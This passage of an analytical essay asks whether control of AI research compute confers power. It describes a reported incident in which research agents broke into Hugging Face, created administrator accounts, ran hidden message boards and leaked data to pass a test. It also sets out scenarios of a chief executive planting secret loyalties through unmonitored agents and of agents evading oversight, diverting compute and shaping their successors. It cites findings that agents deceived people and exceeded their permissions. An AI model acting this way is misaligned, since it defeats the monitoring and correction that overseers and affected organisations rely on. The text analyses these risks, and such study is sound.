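| 10 | 2 | 5.24 | 3.33 |

When σ is 2, a developer with many agents can get by with few chips, for example by designing small experiments more carefully. When σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can raise effort above 2 until the developer adds compute. With ten units of labour, doubling the compute raises effort by 83% when σ is 0.5, but by only 21% when σ is 2. Sceptics of very fast AI progress often argue that a shortage of compute will hold it back. If they are right, controlling compute matters more.

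Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how research compute per employee changed at four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Using 27 yearly observations of these companies between 2014 and 2024, they got an estimate of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a developer could run at nearly the size of its best models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The results differ because models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages even though the price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages.

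We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no published figures for research compute, so they assumed research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later paper with seven other economists, they called their own findings on this question inconclusive.

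### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a leading developer's research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and drew on scores of unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

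The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that without unreleased models, the data could support the view that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

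METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls, employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

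Tadepalli objects that training compute is only part of the compute used in R&D. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He calculates that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share of the speed-up to below 50%. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45 (the σ = 1 case above with γ = 0.45), so doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%. To double progress, the company must either double both inputs or increase labour about three and a half times.

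The company might not have bought the extra compute without the agents, so whether to credit that compute to AI is partly an accounting choice. Either way, research compute gets nearly half the credit in Tadepalli's model when both inputs grow together.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was "not confident" in this assessment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company that keeps adding chips may avoid a bottleneck that would stop one with a fixed supply. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other material.

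### How long a lead lasts

Better models give a company power over customers only while the alternatives are worse. Epoch AI has found that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months, and that the median model at the top of its capabilities index stays there for about seven weeks. The top score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, or about 2 points in seven weeks and 5 in four months.

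A customer who can wait seven weeks for an equally good model from a rival has little reason to accept bad terms. This helps explain why developers collect only part of the value they create. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research that found the value of chatbots to their users was substantially greater than the companies' revenue.

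But rankings of released models may understate a company's lead. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models, the first of which finished training in July. Rivals also have unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell who is ahead internally.

Releasing a model also makes it easier to copy. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, which would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion it earned in nine months. Mint says these customers probably include other developers training their models on Claude's answers, so some rivals may be paying Anthropic for access that helps them catch up.

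### Could a lead compound?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems will help build better systems. The company with the best model would use it to do faster research and build an even better model, while its rivals worked with weaker ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes "closing the loop" in this way as the core of its business plan in its stock-market prospectus, and warns that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

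Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on capabilities > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this return is set at 1. With the last factor set at 6.5, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For each round of improvement to match the last, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on engineers'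 reports of their own speed-up. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research productivity by only about half, and each round would be weaker than the one before.

The estimate is fragile, as they acknowledge. One study they list estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%.

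METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed does not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes fast progress from progress that amplifies itself. A developer can become permanently faster because each researcher has a good coding assistant, without each improvement making the next one larger. Self-amplification can also begin before it is visible in the scores. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the data do not show whether it does.

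Critics expect the feedback to run into limits. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute and labour are complements, agents alone can produce explosive progress only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that human researchers could have set off the same explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. Progress might also come in spurts, because AI speeds up the parts of the work that are easy to check, and the gains there can be limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential speed, for example, agents can at most double its speed. Some models of the compounding argument leave such limits aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses only when AI labour can replace human labour, not when a shortage of compute could prevent an explosion.

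Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed these bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026). They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a real acceleration would not necessarily lengthen a company's lead. If two companies have the same resources and learn at the same rate, one that is four months behind stays four months behind however fast both go. But the gap in capability would grow. If capability doubles every eight months, a four-month lead makes the leader's model about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and if it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable. Customers would then find the second-best model a much worse substitute, so the leader could demand more from them.

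To lengthen its lead, a company would need something its rivals lack. It might use its higher revenue to buy more compute, keep its best models to itself, or prevent copying. A shortage of compute would make a longer lead more likely, because a rival can copy an idea more easily than it can obtain a million chips.

### Access to governments

Research compute can contribute to a company's political influence by making it rich or by giving it models that officials care about. Any rich company can lobby, so influence that comes from wealth isn't specific to AI. One way to separate the two is to ask whether an equally rich company without such models would have had the same influence.

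On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nvidia signed even though its main business is selling chips, so a company evidently did not need one of the best models to take part. The terms suited both sides. ETV Bharat reports that the administration had already encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so the companies did not need power over the government to get its agreement.

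Disagreements between the companies and the government are a better test of the companies' power. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, and Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Four of the leading developers asked for a slower pace, and the president refused. The companies may have wanted a slowdown less than they said. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

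AI companies' support for state laws does not establish that they influenced those laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, shortly before it became law in September 2025. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it that December, after changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York completed the amendments in 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027. The companies' support may have helped these laws pass, or the companies may have endorsed laws they found acceptable and expected to pass anyway.

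The industry also spends on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The two groups' aims conflict, so some of the industry's spending cancels out. Oil and pharmaceutical companies spend on elections in much the same way.

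Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration in early 2026 comes closer to isolating the effect of capability. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Claude was valuable to the military, but Anthropic could not use that value to make the department accept its restrictions, because another developer was ready to replace it.

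In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Later that month, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss it. Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly, but revenue had not protected the company in February, and the new model is a better explanation for the meeting. A meeting is still much less than a concession. A company that wants a concession has to get it before officials can find a comparable model elsewhere, and the median model to top Epoch AI's index stays there for about seven weeks.

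## Who ends up holding the power the company gains?

Anthropic probably got its April meeting at the White House because of its model, but the engineers and AI agents whose experiments went into that model acquired no claim on whatever the company gained there. People who argue that research compute brings power often show that experiments make the company stronger, then assume that some of the gain passes to whoever directed the experiments.

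That assumption may hold for some people and not others, so it has to be checked separately for employees, suppliers, chief executives and agents.

### A promise of one fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

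Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on an ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the leadership routinely turned the team down. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a team member, who may have been one of Kahn's sources. Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike, however, wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

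The wording of the pledge left OpenAI a lot of room. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge was also tied to the company's size in July 2023, and OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of that year and the end of 2025. If the pledge covered only chips already running, a fifth of them came to at most about 2% of capacity at the end of 2025. At 5% a year, the share would have been about 0.5%. Both figures would be higher if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, as it may have.

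Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. He also sat on OpenAI's board, and in November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. After Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's compute shortages then got worse, while another said they had existed from the start. On both accounts, the compute budget depended on the goodwill of a few executives. Announcing the budget publicly had not changed that, because the announcement gave nobody a way to enforce it. A published formula and an outside auditor might have made the budget harder to ignore.

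The researchers kept their knowledge and reputations after their budget ended. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whom Fortune (2024) lists among later departures, joined Anthropic later that year. OpenAI still had some power over people who left. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. When the news site Vox reported these terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and promised to change it. Publicity therefore helped former employees keep their shares, but it came too late to help the team get its compute.

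This is one team's experience, told mostly by people who were unhappy with how it ended. It is still good evidence that a promised budget, even a large and public one, gives an employee little power when someone else decides each quarter whether to honour it.

### What moved OpenAI's board

The dispute over Altman's removal involved people with much stronger positions. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed him. The board had legal authority over the whole company, including its research compute. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of its members left.

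Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied the data centres it ran on. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies and found that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over mergers, payouts to partners and changes to OpenAI's structure. The veto did not help Microsoft when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

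Microsoft's contractual right to use OpenAI's technology proved more useful. Nadella said on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft could carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said. Over the weekend Microsoft set up a new subsidiary and estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff, including matching their pay and unvested shares, would cost about $25 billion. Early on Monday Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Nearly 600 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow them.

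Compute alone cannot explain the outcome. Microsoft had the same chips the day before the dismissal, and the board did not consult it. The new factor was the staff's threat to leave. If they had carried it out, the board would have kept its authority over OpenAI's research compute but lost most of the people who knew how to use it.

Money is not a full explanation either. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, but he could not offer them the same models or a comparable supply of chips. Microsoft could, so its compute and its licence made the staff's threat to leave more believable. The staff were not tied to Microsoft, though, since Google also had plenty of chips. Courthouse News reports that Nadella testified he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

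GeekWire's account of the messages between Microsoft and Altman mentions no threat to cut off OpenAI's compute. Microsoft may not have needed to make one, because everyone involved knew that OpenAI used Microsoft's data centres. Cutting OpenAI off would also have damaged Microsoft's own products, which ran on OpenAI's models. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had diverted scarce compute from its own AI teams to OpenAI and had taken on a "massive dependency" by doing so.

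Nobody can cleanly separate the influence of Microsoft's compute from that of its money, because much of the money was spent on compute. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive testified that its OpenAI-related spending would pass $100 billion by June 2026, of which only $13 billion was investment. The rest included data centres and the cost of running OpenAI's models.

Microsoft gained some influence over the new board. Altman asked Nadella and his colleagues about possible members, and Nadella objected to two people with ties to Microsoft's competitors. He later testified that the board could have ignored him. Fortune (2023) concluded that money had won and that Nadella could expect fewer surprises. The order of events suggests that the staff deserve at least as much credit for the outcome. They were hard to replace, they had another employer waiting, and they acted together.

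That kind of threat would weaken if AI agents did most of the research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, expect labour movements to have limited leverage over companies that need few human workers. A board or chief executive might then be able to keep experiments running even after losing most of the staff. Automating research could therefore shift power inside a company from employees to its leaders, whether or not the agents gained any.

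### A chief executive with loyal models

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes how far a leader might take this. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 in which agents take over AI research at a company called OpenBrain. The later story is about the same company and rests on four premises.

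The first premise is that developers have learned to give models the goals they intend. Many safety researchers doubt that this will happen in time, and the AI Futures Project agrees that the premise might well be false. The second is that nobody can reliably check which goals a model has, so a secret loyalty could go unnoticed. The group admits that these premises are in tension, because a developer that can't check a model's goals has trouble knowing that its training worked. Both could be true if training usually succeeded but tests of a model's goals were easy to fool.

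The third premise is that one company has a commanding lead, since rivals with equally good models could resist a takeover. Leads among released models are currently short, which counts against this premise. But OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals, and a lead of that length matters far more when progress is very fast. The last premise is that the chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

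In the story, hundreds of thousands of agents do most of OpenBrain's research by July 2027. The chief executive fears the government will push him aside. He has a private copy of a model called Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether the company's models could be made loyal to him. According to Agent-3, this would require access to certain databases and clusters, and someone would have to switch off some of the monitoring. The chief executive already has many of the permissions, and he gets the rest from compliant employees by telling them he is investigating spies. Copies of Agent-3 then train the company's models on a corrupted dataset. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow its official rules but serves the chief executive.

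Soon afterwards the president places OpenBrain under an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then he no longer needs it. Agent-4 passes on its loyalty to the chief executive to Agent-5, which helps persuade the government to combine the country's AI projects under OpenBrain. Agent-5 then spreads through the economy and the armed forces. It hides weaknesses in the software of autonomous weapons, promotes the chief executive on social media and quietly undermines his rivals. The chief executive eventually makes the decisions, although the president remains in office.

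Personal control of research is decisive at one point in this story, the secret retraining in August 2027. That step probably needs little compute by OpenBrain's standards, but it does need permissions, an unmonitored agent and a period without inspection. The later steps take an enormous amount of compute, because Agent-5 must run across the country, but the government and OpenBrain's customers have their own reasons to provide it. The chief executive's power also outlasts his control of the research, since he loses his access before he gains anything outside the company.

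Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over by themselves. These are guesses, and they also cover other methods. The group also points out that outsiders could not tell whether a chief executive was using a loyal AI or an AI was using him. If the second premise is true, he could not tell either, because he has no reliable way to inspect the model's goals.

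Stix and colleagues describe a less detailed version, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's newest model. They use it to plan, persuade and exploit other people's psychological weaknesses, so they don't need human helpers who might refuse or tell others. The company might have made its decisive progress through better software on chips it already had, so outsiders watching for large hardware purchases would see nothing unusual.

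The same report considers a case without a plot, in which a government comes to depend on one company's AI for strategic work and the people who control that AI gain political power. This seems more likely than a secret retraining, because it requires no crime and no hidden change to a model. But the chief executive benefits only while he keeps his job, and Altman's dismissal showed how suddenly a board can remove one. Altman got his job back with the help of staff and a supplier who wanted him there.

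### How an agent might gain influence

*AI 2027* and the other main scenario in Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* follow an agent with no human sponsor. In the Apollo scenario, a company tells an AI system to improve its AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it harder work, more resources and more freedom. Then ethics reviews, legal checks and staff disagreements begin to slow it down. Whenever the system gets around one of these obstacles and its work improves, training rewards the evasion along with the result.

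After enough of this, the system may habitually seek resources and avoid oversight, and hide that it does so. It gains access to data centres, other agents and the development of its successors, which it could use to run secret research projects and eventually gain covert control of the company. Stix and colleagues imagine millions of copies working throughout the company and its business partners, at which point people might be unable to take back control.

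In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. After staff find evidence of the misalignment, the story splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company and government members fears losing the lead to China, so it keeps using Agent-4. Agent-5 then wins the trust of officials, who give it more and more authority. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and later shuts it down, and people stay in charge.

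The two stories share most of their steps, and only some of those steps depend on compute.

| Step | Compute the agent needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company comes to rely on its work | A great deal, which the company provides openly | Good results |
| Leaders trust it with more | Little extra | A record of success, and secrecy about any evasions |
| It shapes its successor | Little, if a small change to the data is enough | Secrecy, and copies that favour the same successor |
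| It runs research of its own | A great deal, diverted from other work | Secrecy, including false usage records |
| It influences the company's dealings | Only the inference that produces its advice | Trust, and copies that give consistent advice |

An agent would use most of its compute on the first step, doing work the company wanted done. Secret research is the only step that needs a lot of unapproved compute. It is also the easiest to detect, because the scheduler records jobs and other teams notice missing chips. An agent could skip this step and still reach the last one.

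That last step might look ordinary. Suppose the company's agents prepare its offer to a chip supplier, draft its reply to a regulator and brief the chief executive before a meeting with a minister. A consistent slant in all three could change what the company did. But a different copy of the model would probably write each document, so the copies would have to slant their work the same way without seeing what the others wrote. They might do this by default if training had given them all the same disposition, but they would need to communicate to adapt a plan to events. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to exchange messages, which later gave METR a record to investigate.

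### Power without legal title

An agent that completed all these steps would still own nothing and could not sue to keep its compute budget. Stix and colleagues themselves write that people could overcome any bargaining power AI systems currently have, and that a company could train the systems not to strike.

Replacement is a harder problem for the agent. Stix and colleagues expect developers to swap in a better research model as soon as they have one. In their example, AI help raises the growth of algorithmic efficiency from threefold a year to ninefold. The company then makes what used to be a year's progress in six months, because the square root of nine is three. This doubles the speed of progress, though they call it a tripling of the rate; tripling the speed would require 27-fold growth a year. If the company changed its research model after every threefold gain, each model would be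 in use for six months instead of a year. An agent that sped up research would therefore bring forward its own replacement. Its influence would largely end then, unless it had shaped its successor and the successor shared its goals.

People could also go back to an older model, rent a rival's, or do some of the work themselves.

The best reply to these objections is that power can rest on dependence, as Emerson and Mechanic argued, and dependence doesn't require ownership. OpenAI's employees owned none of the chips they used in 2023, but they still helped defeat a board with legal authority over the whole company. An AI agent might be in a similar position if the company could not do research without it. It might not even have to make a demand, because leaders who expected to lose a year's progress by withdrawing it could play down signs that it was misaligned, as the committee does in one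 ending of *AI 2027*.

The comparison with the employees is weaker in other ways. They had jobs waiting at Microsoft, whereas an agent needs someone willing to run it. They could also all read the same letter and decide to sign it, while copies of a model would need a way to communicate and a shared goal.

A company may also depend heavily on AI agents in general without depending much on any one model. Suppose agents produce 80% of a company's research, and an older model could do the same work 90% as well. Withdrawing the current model would reduce the company's research output by about 8%. The loss would approach 80% only if older models couldn't do the work, rivals refused to help and the staff had forgotten how to do it themselves.

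A company could measure this directly by taking its best model away from several teams for a month, giving them an older or rival model, and comparing what they finished with the output of similar teams. It could also ask staff to restart a failed training run, or explain the code behind the next model, without the agents' help. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on agents' share of the work can't replace such a trial, because they would be just as high if an older model could do nearly all of that work.

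The leaders' decisions under pressure would be stronger evidence. If they found that a research model was misaligned but kept using it because a release was due, that would show they could not easily do without it. Repeated exceptions to security rules would also suggest this. OpenAI quickly moved away from Astra in August 2026, which suggests the company could easily do without that model, although it had other models to run on the chips.

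A company might depend heavily on its agents without having given them any power of their own. If the agents pursued only the goals the company set, this dependence would mostly make the company more vulnerable to whoever could cut off the models or the chips. Evidence that the agents had power would have to show them using the dependence for other ends, for example by writing tools that only they could maintain or by withholding help from people trying to replace them.

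## Do shutdowns and outside institutions make such compute politically inert?

A sceptic could accept that a company depends on its AI agents but still expect this to have no political effect, because the company can switch off the chips and the agents have no votes, property or police to help them outside the company. This objection goes further than the claim that chip-hours can't be exchanged for anything else, since it would mean that research compute has no political effect at all, whoever controls it.

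### The argument from normal technology

Much of the case for this view comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, greatly but over decades. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and think people can let AI become more capable without letting it become powerful. Their proposed methods for limiting its power include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and permissions that cover only what a task requires.

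*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that better AI methods change little until someone builds products from them and organisations learn to use those products. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. A World Bank presentation of the same title by Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, and stresses the big gap between models and products.

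*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises related forecasts about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human mental work. It compares them to an alchemist's dream of a liquid that dissolves everything, including human institutions.

These writers discuss AI in general, so applying their arguments to research compute is a reconstruction. It might run as follows:

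1. The company can take the compute back whenever it wants.
2. Someone will notice misuse before it does much harm.
3. Power outside the company depends on law, other people's consent, physical assets and the slow adoption of new technology, and a compute budget provides none of these.
4. Control of research compute therefore has no political effect of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the view that research compute is politically inert when they write that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of research doesn't directly affect them. But they might well reject that conclusion, because they leave military AI out of their analysis and consider the concentration of power in one very large company a bigger problem than AI accidents.

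### Taking the chips back

OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of whether a developer can take compute away from its agents. On 20 July 2026, the day it linked its own agents to the attack, OpenAI shut down the container service used in training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in the first hours of that day responders ended six workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages.

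By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of research models mainly responsible. Two days later it stopped all training and inference related to the model itself. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

This supports the sceptic, because the agents lost their chips within days even though they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. But shutting down the last version took nine days, even with the whole company working on the problem.

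An earlier intervention had achieved much less, because a company can quickly withdraw compute only from activity it knows about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that heavy use by agents crashed an internal store of software packages on 4 July. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased the agents' message board. The responders did not know that the board existed, so they had no reason to stop the agents from building another. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board and regained access to the internet.

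OpenAI's later stops covered more of its research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

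Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

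OpenAI's leadership can evidently withdraw compute from agents and from the researchers who work with them. The pauses are much weaker evidence that anyone can withdraw compute from the leadership, because OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when to resume.

Stopping a model also loses the company valuable time. Eleven days is only 3% of a year, but more than a fifth of the seven weeks that the median leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. A company close to a release might therefore hesitate to stop a model, even if it could do so in an hour.

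### What remains after a shutdown

Switching off the chips ends whatever is running on them but does not undo what the agents or their users have already made, copied or released.

| Result of using the compute | After the company withdraws the chips | Who could still remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents | They stop | Nobody needs to |
| A released model that the company runs | It continues on the chips that serve customers | The company |
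| An open-weight model | Downloaded copies continue to work | Each person who has a copy |
| Code in other people's software | It stays until they update the software | The software's maintainers and users |
| Stolen data | Copies stay wherever someone has put them | Whoever holds the copies |

Software in use can keep a flaw for months after its developers have corrected it. During its tests in September, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they had not released a new version at the time, so people using the released version still had the flaw. A flaw that an AI agent planted in a tool like this could remain there long after the agent had lost its chips.

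Stolen data can also remain available after the agents that took it are shut down. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where other people could have downloaded it. Even after cancelling any stolen passwords, Hugging Face could not have made those people delete their copies. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

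The attack caused harm that continued after the agents had stopped, but it gave them no lasting power. OpenAI found that the agents were trying to satisfy a condition that its version of the test did not contain, so the attack did not improve their scores.

A secret preference in a released model is more promising for an insider who wants lasting influence, because taking away her compute budget would not remove it. The company would have to discover the preference and then retrain or withdraw the model.

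### Small deployments and large ones

Withdrawal is useful only if somebody notices the misuse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest outside assessment of whether developers would. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR then asked whether agents could start an unauthorised deployment, meaning a group of agents running without the developer's knowledge or permission. (METR calls this a "rogue deployment".)

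It considered whether the agents could do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small deployment but could not make it very hard to remove. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

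METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. An Anthropic employee had started this project separately, but METR included the findings in its risk report. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rein thought that a misaligned agent might get away with one harmful action but would need many to achieve anything important. He expected the company to catch such an agent within days, or at most weeks. The agents were also poor at planning. When Rein gave Anthropic's best models 16 good strategies for defeating the monitoring and 16 bad ones, the models did little better than chance at telling which were good.

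Size matters because each additional harmful action can raise an agent's chance of being caught. Suppose monitoring covers 75% of an agent's actions and catches half of the harmful ones it covers. Each harmful action then has a 37.5% chance of discovery. If the chances are independent, an agent that takes ten such actions has about a 99% chance of being caught at least once. But gaps in monitoring may not be random. An agent that worked entirely in an unmonitored system could take hundreds of harmful actions without ever appearing in the records.

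The 75% is realistic. METR later estimated that monitoring covered 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic for models at the level of GPT-5.5 and above, according to The Insider's Russian news report *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*.

METR also looked for motives and found that agents facing very hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. This fits the July attack, in which the agents were trying to pass a test. An agent might take extra compute for the same reason, and a company would need to notice that too.

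These findings date from the spring, and METR expected larger and more durable deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

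The companies control much of what outside assessors can publish. METR let the four participants in its spring assessment leave without an announcement and remove private information about themselves. It did not need their approval for the final report, but it chose to leave out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important. Anthropic had more control over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it could have vetoed. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, if assessors need a company's consent to publish, the companies with the most to hide may be the most likely to keep findings from the public.

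### From eight weeks to three hours

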